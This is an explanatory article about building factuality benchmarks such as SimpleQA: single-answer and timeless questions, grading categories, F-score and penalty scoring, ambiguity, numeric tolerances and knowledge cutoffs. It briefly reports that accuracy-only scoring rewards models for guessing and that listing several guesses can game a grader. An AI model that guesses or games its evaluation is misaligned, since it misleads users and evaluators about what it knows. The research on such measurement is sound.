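# Designing Factuality Datasets Around Timeless, Single-Answer Questions

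## What timeless, single-answer questions are and why datasets use them

A timeless, single-answer question is a short factual question with exactly one right answer that will not change over time. Researchers collect such questions into datasets to test what a language model can recall. A typical example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in October 2024, is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The dataset stores "Michio Sugeno" as the reference answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how SimpleQA was built, and later datasets have copied much of its design.

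Responses to this item are easy to grade. The answer is a person's name, so a response can be just a few words long. The award and the year together identify one recipient, and because the event is over, Sugeno will still be the right answer in ten years. Anyone who has the reference answer can grade a response by comparing two names, without knowing anything about the award. Small changes in wording would make grading harder. "Who received the award most recently?" is a mutable question, meaning its right answer changes with events. Naming the year makes it a time-anchored question, which is as timeless as one about somebody's birthplace. "What is Michio Sugeno known for?" has many acceptable answers at many levels of detail.

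Wrong answers to mutable questions are also harder to interpret. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer became false after the 2024 Paris games, but it is consistent with the model's training data. *HalluLens* therefore counts it as a factuality failure rather than a hallucination, a term it reserves for output that conflicts with the training data or the user's input. Outdated training data cannot explain a wrong answer to a timeless question about an event that the data covers.

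The questions test parametric knowledge, which is what a model can recall from its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without search, tools or supplied documents. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) compared the task to a closed-book exam. Excluding outside help matters a lot for SimpleQA because its answers are on the web by design. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the dataset to 1,000 cleaner questions and found that scores became nearly perfect once models could use tools. Without tools, the best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% correctly.

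### Why designers narrowed the task

Many requests to a language model call for paragraphs, which are hard to check. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) says the dataset is restricted to short questions because a long response can contain dozens of factual claims. Bang and colleagues' test of long responses shows how much work checking them takes. A language model first splits each sentence into separate claims, and a single sentence about the flag of the Empress of Japan yields three. A second program searches for Wikipedia pages on the people and things named in the prompt, cuts the pages into passages and keeps the five that best match the claim. The same language model then judges whether these passages support the claim. A mistake at any step alters the score. The Rosenblatt question needs only one comparison because its answer contains a single claim.

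Short-answer datasets existed well before 2024. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) released 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) took its questions from real Google queries that several people had typed within a short period. Both teams designed their datasets to test reading, so a system receives documents along with each question and finds the answer in them. On TriviaQA, two early systems scored 23% and 40%, while humans scored 80%.

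Roberts and colleagues trained several sizes of T5, a Google language model, to answer questions without any documents. Scores rose with model size on both datasets. The best version had around 11 billion parameters and extra training in filling in names and dates missing from Wikipedia sentences. It scored 35.2% on Natural Questions and 61.6% on TriviaQA, which was competitive with most systems that could look things up.

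Scores of this kind depended heavily on the grading, which at the time meant string matching. Roberts and colleagues read 150 T5 responses to Natural Questions that string matching had rejected, and found that only 62% were really wrong. Twenty differed from the reference answer only in phrasing. Another twenty were correct answers that the annotators had not listed. For example, the annotators gave only "florida" as the place where the US launches space shuttles, while T5 named the launch complex at the Kennedy Space Center. The remaining seventeen questions had no definite answer without knowing when they were asked or which article they referred to, such as one about the latest version of Microsoft Office 2010.

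Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, found a far larger gap between string matching and human judgment for a model that wrote longer responses. On 301 questions from Natural Questions, InstructGPT scored 12.6% by string matching and 71.4% by human judgment. The human judges disagreed about 13.6% of the answers, mostly where the question was ambiguous, required a list or had an answer that depended on the date. A better grader can handle differences in phrasing but can do little about a question that has several right answers or a changing one, so the question itself has to be worded to avoid those problems.

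The older datasets had also become so easy that they could no longer distinguish between strong models. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports that human judges accepted about 80% of GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions and about 86% on TriviaQA. Some of the rejections on Natural Questions may reflect faulty labels, which would leave even less room for real improvement, since Kwiatkowski and colleagues put the precision of their short answers in that dataset at 84%.

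SimpleQA's designers wanted questions that were both harder and cleaner. They set five criteria:

- The question has a single, indisputable answer, and its wording fixes the level of detail ("which city", "what year").
- The answer does not change over time.
- A web page supports the answer, and a second annotator who has not seen it arrives at the same one.
- At least one of four responses that OpenAI models give to the question is wrong.
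- The question was already answerable on 31 December 2023, so that a model whose training text reaches that date has had a chance to learn the answer.

The annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, wrote the questions by hand while browsing the web, and the designers estimate that about 3% of the finished questions are faulty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same rules for FACTS Parametric, a Google dataset of 2,104 questions. Each question targets one fact with one distinct answer, and the fact is either static or tied to a date. The main difference is that the Google team started with questions many users had shown an interest in and required that Wikipedia contain the answer.

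### The three grades and the summary measures

SimpleQA uses a language model as its grader. The model receives written instructions, the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns one of three grades. One SimpleQA question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

- *Correct*: the response contains the reference answer in full and nothing that contradicts it. "Wout Weghorst" passes, and so does a sentence that adds the minutes of his goals.
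- *Incorrect*: the response contradicts the reference answer, even in a hedged way. "Virgil van Dijk" fails, and so does a response that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too.
- *Not attempted*: the response does not give the full answer and contradicts nothing. "I don't know" belongs here, as does advice to search the internet.

The third grade, "not attempted", lets a dataset treat abstention, or declining to answer, differently from error. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader about two. However, the boundary between "incorrect" and "not attempted" is partly conventional. Under SimpleQA's instructions, a response that lists several candidates without settling on one is incorrect. Haas and colleagues changed the instructions to count such a response as not attempted, so abstention rates from the two versions are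 not strictly comparable.

Let *c* be the number of correct responses, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number not attempted. Wei and colleagues define two measures and then combine them:

- Overall correct = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *n*), the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- Correct given attempted = *c* / (*c* + *i*), the share it answers correctly among those it tries.
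- F-score = the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high F-score by answering three easy questions and abstaining on everything else. As an alternative, Wei and colleagues suggest a penalty *p* for wrong answers. A correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*p*, and the model's score is the average over all questions.

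Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Model A answers everything and gets 40 right. Model B answers 50, gets 35 right and abstains on the rest.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / incorrect / not attempted | 40 / 60 / 0 | 35 / 15 / 50 |
| Overall correct | 40% | 35% |
| Correct given attempted | 40% | 70% |
| F-score | 40% | 46.7% |
| Average score with *p* = 1 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
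| Average score with *p* = 9 | −5.00 | −1.00 |

A ranks first on overall correct, and B ranks first on every other measure. The rankings of real models also depend on the measure. On FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 abstained on 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3, so it had the higher F-score, 59.7 to 57.6. The dataset's headline figure is still accuracy over all questions, although Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy under that measure.

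The F-score also has a weakness, which Wei and colleagues credit the computer scientist Adam Kalai with pointing out. A model always raises its expected F-score by guessing when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is often lower, because each additional attempt adds 1 to the formula's denominator and a right answer adds 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score, which for Model B is about 23%.

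Under the penalty rule, the designer chooses the penalty *p* for a wrong answer, which determines how likely a guess must be to be right before it is worth making. A guess with chance *q* of being right earns *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only when *q* exceeds *p* / (1 + *p*). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. At *p* = 9, none of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 would have scored above zero. The choice of *p* is somewhat arbitrary unless the designer knows how much harm an error does.

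### Deciding what a model knows

Developers who want a model to answer what it knows and abstain on the rest can also use these questions to find out what that particular model knows. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

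A model cannot infer a person's birthday from patterns, so if it has not stored the date, it can only guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues derive from this that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. They argue that later training fails to remove such errors because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under that scoring, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain.

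One way to train a model not to guess starts with labeling each question by whether the model knows the answer. Developers determine this by grading the model's own responses. Single-answer questions help keep these labels accurate. If a question has two correct answers but the dataset stores only one, a model that gives the other is labeled "does not know", and training then teaches it to withhold a correct answer.

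Some work uses graded answers without a separate label. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that trains a model at many confidence targets. At a target of *t*, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*t* / (1 − *t*). At a target of 90%, the penalty is 9, as in the example above. The paper finds that these rewards give a model little direct signal to distinguish between targets, and proposes a schedule for varying the target during training.

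Closed-book accuracy is also a rough measure of what a model has memorised. In *NanoKnow* (2026), larger versions of nanochat, a small open model, answered more of the Natural Questions from memory, and every version improved when given a passage from its training data that contained the answer. This suggests that many of the closed-book errors were failures to recall facts seen in training.

Single-answer questions also let researchers measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and found that the models consistently overstated it. They also asked a model each question 100 times and compared the frequency of its most common answer with that answer's accuracy. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the two figures roughly matched. This second method depends on each question having a single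 answer, because a model that alternated between two right answers would look unsure of both.

Models can abstain too often. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models on short questions that another model had written from Wikipedia pages, which the tested models had presumably seen in training. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 83% of the questions and answered under 9% correctly. GPT-4o declined 4% and answered 53% correctly, but 45% of the answers it gave were wrong.

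All of these uses depend on questions that differ from much of what people ask. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave annotators real Google queries, the annotators rejected 14% as ambiguous, incomprehensible or otherwise unfit, and found a short answer on the accompanying Wikipedia page for only 36%. Wei and colleagues also leave open whether a model that gives accurate short answers will write accurate long ones. Timeless, single-answer questions give designers grades and labels they can largely trust, but it is unclear how much ordinary factual knowledge they exclude and whether the results hold for that knowledge.

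## Writing a question so that only one answer is right

"Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two correct answers: Chicago, and the law firm Sidley & Austin. If a dataset stores only one of them, a model that gives the other gets no credit. Wei and colleagues therefore required SimpleQA's writers to state the scope of the answer, so this question would have to ask "which city" or "which company". For most repairs, the writer finds out what else could count as an answer and adds a few words to rule it out.

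### Where extra answers come from

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to questions from Natural Questions. For each answer, the workers edited the question as little as possible so that no other answer fitted. The team also sorted 100 questions by their sources of ambiguity, and some had more than one. In 39% it was unclear which event the question referred to, in 27% which property, in 23% which person or thing, and in 16% what kind of answer was expected.

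The Obama question doesn't specify the kind of answer. Neither does "Who sings the song What a Beautiful Name?", which could be answered with either the group Hillsong Live or the lead singer, Brooke Ligertwood. The workers rewrote it as two questions, one asking "which group" and the other asking for "the lead singer".

A "when" question leaves the level of detail open, because "1961" and "August 4, 1961" are both true of Barack Obama's birth. SimpleQA's writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead. The reference answer then has to match the level of detail the question asks for. Haas and colleagues found date questions in SimpleQA whose reference answers were more or less precise than the question required, and corrected those answers from the sources.

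A question about a quantity needs to specify a unit and often a method. One question that made it into SimpleQA asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of 6,000 questions on professional subjects such as law and health, includes the required format in the question. One asks for the heating value of coal coke "in million Btu per short ton (to one decimal place)". Counts are also ambiguous when people disagree about what to include. The second season of the anime *Seven Deadly Sins* has 25 episodes, or 26 with a special that some lists count separately, so the question must specify whether to include the special.

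A question can have two right answers if the event it asks about happened twice. SimpleQA included a question about the year the Pacific National Exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car was there in both 2014 and 2015. Asking for the first year would fix the question, provided the writer checks that there was no earlier display. When the two events differ in kind, adding one word can make clear which is meant. Meredith and Derek of *Grey's Anatomy* marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7, so "In what season do they legally marry?" has one answer.

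Shared names are easy to miss because a writer usually has one person in mind. The answer to "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" is 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr. and 91.5 for Clay Matthews III. Adding the suffix is enough to fix that question, but other names need a description, as in SimpleQA's question about "the Colombian soccer player Juan Guzmán born in 1988". *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) contains test questions about people who share a name, such as Abe Lincoln the president and Abe Lincoln the musician, and requires each question to contain enough information to identify the right one. Writers can check a name against Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) used these pages to find questions such as where Michael Jordan went to school.

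### Conflicting answers and compatible ones

A question can have several right answers without being ambiguous. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call a question ambiguous only if two of its valid answers cannot both be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta are capitals of different Georgias. "Where is the Colosseum?" is unambiguous because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct under the same interpretation. When Lee and colleagues applied this test to Min's dataset, they reclassified 206 supposedly ambiguous questions as unambiguous. One was about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, and its listed answers were a peak, a state and a country that all contain the tree.

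By the same test, the Obama question is unambiguous, since the couple met both in Chicago and at the firm. The question about Lennon's car is also unambiguous, because the car was on display in both years. The single-answer rule is stricter than a ban on ambiguity because the dataset stores only one reference answer. If the valid answers conflict, the writer has to decide which question to ask. If they are compatible, the writer can either narrow the question or keep it and accept more answers.

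### Specifying the reference answer

The simplest way to accept more answers is to list aliases. In Min's dataset, each answer is a set of acceptable strings, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan", and no string may belong to two different answers. SimpleQA stores a single reference answer and instructs the grader to accept variants, including misspelled names, "Michelle" as the name of Barack Obama's wife, and "San Francisco" where the reference answer is "San Francisco, California". If the reference answer contains more than the question requires, part of it is enough. For the episode in which Derek and Meredith legally marry, the reference answer is "Season 7, Episode 20: White Wedding", and the grader accepts either "Season 7, Episode 20" or "White Wedding".

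Lists of aliases are rarely complete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared string matching with human judgments of 141 model answers to questions from older datasets. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any response that contained a listed answer reduced wrongful rejections to 19 but also accepted two wrong answers. Language-model graders that receive only the reference answers have a milder form of the same problem. In a set of 624 answers, some of them from the same pilot study, one such grader wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

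Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that accepts a response if it matches the reference answer and otherwise checks it against a short note of evidence from Wikipedia. The program that writes the note receives the question but not the response, so the response cannot influence the evidence. FactForm took less credit away from correct answers than the graders without evidence did, but it gave wrong answers more credit than the strictest of those graders did. Grading questions written to have one answer should require such evidence less often, because fewer valid answers will be missing from the reference answers.

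Aliases are interchangeable, but answers at different levels of detail are not equally useful. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed a format called GRANOLA, in which the reference is an ordered list of sets. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the most detailed set contains "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican". "London" can come next, and then "UK". The format gives two scores:

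- *Accuracy* is 1 if the response matches an answer at any level, and 0 otherwise.
- *Informativeness* is exp(−*λ*(*i* − 1)), where *i* is the most detailed level that the response matches. It is 0 if there is no match.

The designer chooses *λ*, which sets how quickly the informativeness score falls as answers get vaguer. With *λ* = 0.5, "The Barbican" scores 1, "London" about 0.61 and "UK" about 0.37, though all three count as accurate.

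Yona and colleagues added such lists to 12,452 existing questions by giving a language model the original answer and short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They checked 124 questions by hand and found that every generated answer was factually correct. But in 9% of cases, an answer was no vaguer than the one before it. Another 6% included an answer that the question's wording already gives away, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer. A list has to stop before it reaches answers like these, which a model can give without knowing anything about the subject, such as "Earth" for where a person was born.

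Accepting answers at several levels of precision can reveal partial knowledge that a single reference answer misses. When asked repeatedly for the economist Mark Bils's birthday, ChatGPT gave three different dates, all in 1958, the correct year. Grading against the full date gives no credit for the year. Yona and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and used a language model to extract what the responses had in common, which for Bils would be "1958". When they graded these combined answers at every level of precision, accuracy rose by almost 20 percentage points on average. Accepting vaguer answers made little difference to the accuracy of ordinary responses, because the models tended to give precise answers even when those were wrong.

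When a question in a single-answer dataset asks "what date", a response that gives only the year earns no credit, but graders differ on whether it is wrong or incomplete. SimpleQA's definition of "not attempted" covers a response that omits part of the reference answer and contradicts nothing in it. Yet one example in the grader's instructions marks a bare "Malia" as incorrect when the question asks for the names of Obama's children. Another marks a response as not attempted if it names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other daughter. A bare "1958" in response to "what date" could therefore be graded as incorrect or not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) grades SimpleQA with a shorter prompt that removes this ambiguity by marking incomplete answers incorrect.

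*AA-Omniscience* has a separate grade, "partially correct", for an answer that is accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. Its main index is the average score multiplied by 100, where a wrong answer scores -1 and a partial answer or an abstention scores 0. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses the same questions and grading prompt but counts partial answers as correct and leaves unanswered questions out of the total, so accuracy figures from the two papers are not comparable.

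### How close a number has to be

SimpleQA's original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. With a reference answer of "120k", both "115k" and "124k" pass because they round to 120k, while "113k" fails. How strict this rule is depends on how many digits the source printed. One example in the instructions, meant to show that a response may omit the unit, contradicts the rule by accepting "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres.

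Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with a range written into each reference answer, and chose its width based on the type and size of the quantity. The shares below are out of 201 numeric items.

| Margin | Quantities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact match) | Counts up to 50, and values that are exact by nature | 44% |
| About 1% | Measurements and ordinary counts, generally from 51 to 10,000 | 42% |
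| About 5% | Large-scale figures, generally above 10,000 | 6% |
| Excluded | Identifiers, codes and faulty values | 8% |

One question asks how many UN Volunteers served across 54 United Nations missions and agencies in 2019. The original reference answer was 8,282, and the original grader marked a model's answer of 8,333 incorrect. The new reference answer accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,333 is now correct. Adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% without removing any questions.

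The new ranges are not always wider. In the revised instructions, the example answer "120k" has a range of 118k to 122k, which excludes 115k and 124k. Percentage margins also work poorly for some quantities. A margin of 1% on the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, would cover more than 30 kilometres in each direction, and the stored range is far narrower. Another question asks for "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 but accepts any figure within about 5%, a range of more than 200,000 visitors. A model that follows the wording and abstains because it can give only an approximate figure loses a point it could have earned by guessing.

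### Hedged answers and extra information

To find weaknesses in the original grader, Haas and colleagues had it mark responses from several models ten times each, with settings that made its output vary. They then read the responses whose ten grades differed most.

Some of these responses were correct but contained additional facts. Asked who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa and added that he stayed in office until May 1950. Under the revised instructions, the grader considers only the direct answer. Extra information, including a correction to the question, does not matter unless it contradicts the reference answer. This makes grading more consistent, but a response can now name the right governor, get the rest of his career wrong and still count as correct. The prompt in *Cortex* instead marks a response incorrect if it adds a false claim.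 FactForm falls in between, since it reduces the score only for a false statement about what was asked.

Other responses hedged. The revised instructions let a response mention several candidates as long as it finally commits to one, which determines the grade. Haas and colleagues moved responses that never commit from "incorrect" to "not attempted" so that a model gains nothing by listing guesses. Such a list earns no credit, but it lowers the F-score less than before, because an abstention lowers the score less than an incorrect response does.

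The revision also added examples of indirect refusals, such as a claim that no information about the subject exists. When asked how long a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model responded that the show never gives the number, but the reference answer is seven years.

For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues added a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the grader cannot determine whether a response matches the reference answer. They also had the grader grade each response three times and averaged the results. Averaging reduces random variation between grades, but it cannot correct errors caused by a wrong or unclear instruction.

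### Catching faulty wording

While SimpleQA's writers were working, Wei and colleagues used several ChatGPT classifiers to check the questions for violations such as missing units, multiple answers and answers that change over time. Each classifier was a prompt with a few worked examples. Flagged questions went back to their writers for revision. At the end of this stage, ChatGPT corrected grammar and punctuation without changing the content.

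Wei and colleagues do not print these prompts, but *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) includes one for a similar task, in which a model must mark any words that could lead knowledgeable people to give different factual answers. The listed causes include names that refer to several well-known things, such as "the flash", the title of television series from 1990 and 2014. Another is a missing detail, as in "Who won the world cup?", which specifies neither the sport nor the year.

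A classifier that reads only the question can detect a missing unit, but it cannot detect that Lennon's car returned to the exhibition in 2015 unless it has already learned that fact. Min and colleagues found that their workers often noticed an ambiguity only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. Their best-known example asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, which has two answers because the premiere and the general release were twelve days apart. The need for facts outside the question probably explains why some questions with two answers passed SimpleQA's classifiers.

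Jackson and colleagues also automated the revision, using a program that either rewrites a faulty question or drops it. The question "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" makes sense only alongside the original documentation, so the program rewrote it to name the programming language and the operation. It dropped a question about how much a copper mine would produce at a certain copper price.

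FACTS Parametric has wording rules that partly overlap with SimpleQA's:

- Each question asks for one atomic fact. This rules out queries such as "Who was british pm and viceroy during quit India movement?", which needs two names.
- The question states or strongly implies the type of answer or the level of detail.
- The answer is a short name, number or term. Yes/no questions are out because a model can guess the answer.

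SimpleQA's criteria do not include the first rule, and some of its questions combine facts. Haas and colleagues classified 7.3% of the questions in their cleaned version as requiring several steps. One example is a question about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, which requires knowing both birth dates.

FACTS Parametric is more lenient on the second rule, accepting an implied level of detail where SimpleQA requires an explicit one. Many of its questions look like search queries. For "kevin abstract hometown", the reference answer is "Corpus Christi, Texas", and the reader has to infer that a hometown is a city. Another, "triphosgene boiling point (°C)", states the unit and has an accepted range of 203 to 206. "cristian mijares record" requires more guesswork, because it mentions neither boxing nor a date, and the expected answer is the boxer's 59 wins,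 9 losses and 2 draws.

### How far a rewrite can go

The Harry Potter question shows the effect of more precise wording. The film premiered at the Odeon Leicester Square in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in British and American cinemas on 16 November.

| Wording | Right answers |
|---|---|
| When did *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* come out? | 2001; 4 November 2001; 16 November 2001 |
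| In what year did it come out? | 2001 |
| On what date did it come out? | 4 November 2001; 16 November 2001 |
| On what date did it open in British and American cinemas? | 16 November 2001 |
| On what date did it have its premiere at the Odeon Leicester Square? | 4 November 2001 |

Asking for the year the film came out gives a single answer, which is enough for anyone who wanted to know roughly how old it is. Asking for the date allows two answers, the premiere and the cinema release, so the question has to specify the event. Asking when the film opened in cinemas keeps what most people mean by "came out", which is when the public could see it. Asking about the premiere at the Odeon changes that meaning, so someone who wanted the release date would get the wrong day, and someone who knew enough to mention the Odeon would have asked about the premiere in the first place.

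Min and colleagues treat the two dates as equally plausible readings, and the query alone cannot show which one a particular person meant. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) has the same problem. Its prompt instructs a language model to clarify ambiguous questions without changing the original intent, but each clarification must have a different correct answer. If the person meant only one thing, at most one of the clarifications can be the question they were asking.

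Difficulty requirements make this kind of drift more likely. The version that asks for the year is unambiguous, but strong models would probably all answer it correctly, and SimpleQA's rules would then exclude it. The question about the premiere date is more likely to be kept because fewer people ask or write about that date. In *AA-Omniscience*, the program made a similar change when it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" The new question has one answer, but a law student who asked the original would more likely have wanted *Hadley v Baxendale*, the leading English case from 1854.

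Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflected users' interests, so they let annotators correct a faulty question or answer only if the correction left the user's intent unchanged. Otherwise, annotators had to discard the item. SimpleQA's writers had no user's intent to preserve, because they composed their questions from web pages.

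## Making sure the answer does not change over time

A question can have exactly one right answer when someone writes it and a different one a year later. How a designer can prevent this depends on why the answer changes.

| What happens to the answer | Example | A version that stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot change | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | The same question |
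| It changes on a schedule | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board-game prize, most recently? | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres in 2023? |
| It changes irregularly | Who scored the most points in their NBA career? | Who held the NBA career scoring record at the end of 2020? |
| Experts correct the record | How long is the Amazon River? | What length did a particular edition of an encyclopedia give? |

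Corrections to a figure are easy to overlook because the thing it describes stays the same. A new survey can replace the accepted length of the Amazon even if the river has not grown. Agencies routinely publish a first estimate of an economic statistic and revise it later. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan et al., 2026), a set of dated questions about finance, therefore takes US economic indicators from archived versions of the database, as it stood at the end of the month each question belongs to. A question about a revisable figure needs two dates, one for the period the figure describes and one for when the agency published it.

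Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, sorted questions by how fast their answers change. Their dataset, FreshQA, has 600 questions, and three of its four classes are about speed:

- *Never-changing*: the answer almost never changes, as with the breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
- *Slow-changing*: the answer typically changes over several years, as with the number of vehicle models that Tesla offers.
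- *Fast-changing*: the answer typically changes within a year or less, as with Brad Pitt's most recent film.

The fourth class contains questions with a false premise, such as which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

A designer can't decide when to recheck an answer just from how fast it changes. The latest Spiel des Jahres winner and Brad Pitt's latest film are both fast-changing, but only the prize follows a calendar. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) therefore classifies questions both by how often the answer is likely to change and by whether that rate is steady or depends on circumstances.

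A question can also move between classes. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise when Vu and colleagues wrote it, but would become fast-changing if he remarried. Another of their questions, which they class as never-changing, is whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States. The answer is yes, but it was no before 2023, so a model trained on text from 2021 would have learned the opposite. For a fair test of recall, the answer must be settled before the model's training data ends and stay fixed afterwards.

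Labeling a fact as permanent often means predicting that it won't change. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) told their annotators, as a rule of thumb, to treat most facts as established if they had not changed for 20 to 30 years. The annotators adjusted the rule by subject, because astronomers regularly find new record holders, such as the largest known star, while nobody expects to discover a new largest lake. Some of the resulting labels are risky. The year of Mount Vesuvius's last eruption is labeled stable, although another eruption would change it. The number of living elephant species is also labeled stable, although it depends on whether zoologists treat Africa's forest and savanna elephants as one species or two.

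### Anchoring a question in time

A time anchor can be a season or an edition as well as a year. Wei and colleagues give the example "Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*?", whose answer could change whenever a new season came out. Adding "in Season 13" keeps the answer from changing. SimpleQA's question writers typically had to add such a detail to questions about television, films, video games and sport.

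Wei and colleagues did not let question writers add "as of 2023" because they thought it would make the dataset "somewhat contrived". Specifying a TV show's season also fixes the answer, but the season is part of the subject, and a viewer might well ask about it. "As of 2023" only records when the question was written. Writers could have attached it to any question whose answer changes, and the dataset could have filled up with questions about officeholders and running totals that nobody would ask in that form.

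The anchor also has to be precise enough to leave only one answer. Cheng and colleagues use "Who was the US president in 1995?" as a model of a time-anchored question. It has one answer because Bill Clinton was president all year. The same question about 1993 has two answers because George H. W. Bush was in office until 20 January. For a running total, the anchor has to cover a finished period, as in SimpleQA's question about how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017-18 season.

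Removing a question's reference to a particular time can turn a fixed answer into one that changes. *Look It Up* (2025), a study of when models search the web, started with 783 fixed-answer questions and reworded suitable ones in this way. Annotators then checked Wikipedia's revision histories and news reports, and kept a reworded question only if its answer had changed since the models' knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. This left 288 questions. The two versions test different things, because a model can know who held an office in a past year without knowing who holds it now.

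### Choosing a common cutoff

SimpleQA's cutoff of 31 December 2023 is meant to allow fair comparisons between models with different training dates. Without it, a model trained on text up to 2024 could beat an older one just because its training data included later news.

A model's knowledge doesn't stop abruptly on its cutoff date. Li and colleagues measured where it ends by asking models multiple-choice questions about financial facts, grouped by the month in which each fact became public. To each model's monthly accuracy they fitted a curve that starts at a high level, declines and settles at a low level. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data. The model's accuracy fell from 37.0% on facts from January 2025 to 27.2% on those from February, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Claude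 Haiku 5.5 has a stated cutoff of June 2026, but its accuracy began to fall with facts from October 2025 and reached its low level with those from June 2026.

For these two models, accuracy had already reached its low level by the month the developer gave as the cutoff. But OpenAI gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy didn't reach its low level until June. Estimates for some models also vary with the sample of questions. When Li and colleagues resampled the questions for Claude Haiku 4.5, the middle 90% of the estimated dates ran from July 2024 to April 2025.

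These results come from a narrow set of financial facts, but they suggest that a question about December 2023 is harder for a model whose training data ends that month than for one trained a year later. More text about an event usually appears in the months after it. A fair comparison of the two models should therefore use facts that were public well before the earlier cutoff. SimpleQA's rule does not require this gap, since it permits questions about events right up to the date it sets.

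### Detecting mutable questions automatically

Writers can miss that a question's answer may change over time, and checking thousands of existing questions by hand is slow. Pletenev and colleagues built a dataset called EverGreenQA to train and test programs that do this checking. It contains 4,757 factual questions, each labelled as timeless ("evergreen" in their terminology) or mutable. Most came from users of an AI chat assistant. Because most of these users' questions were mutable, the team used GPT-4.1 to generate 1,449 more, mainly to add timeless ones. Trained linguists labelled and answered the users' questions and checked the generated items.

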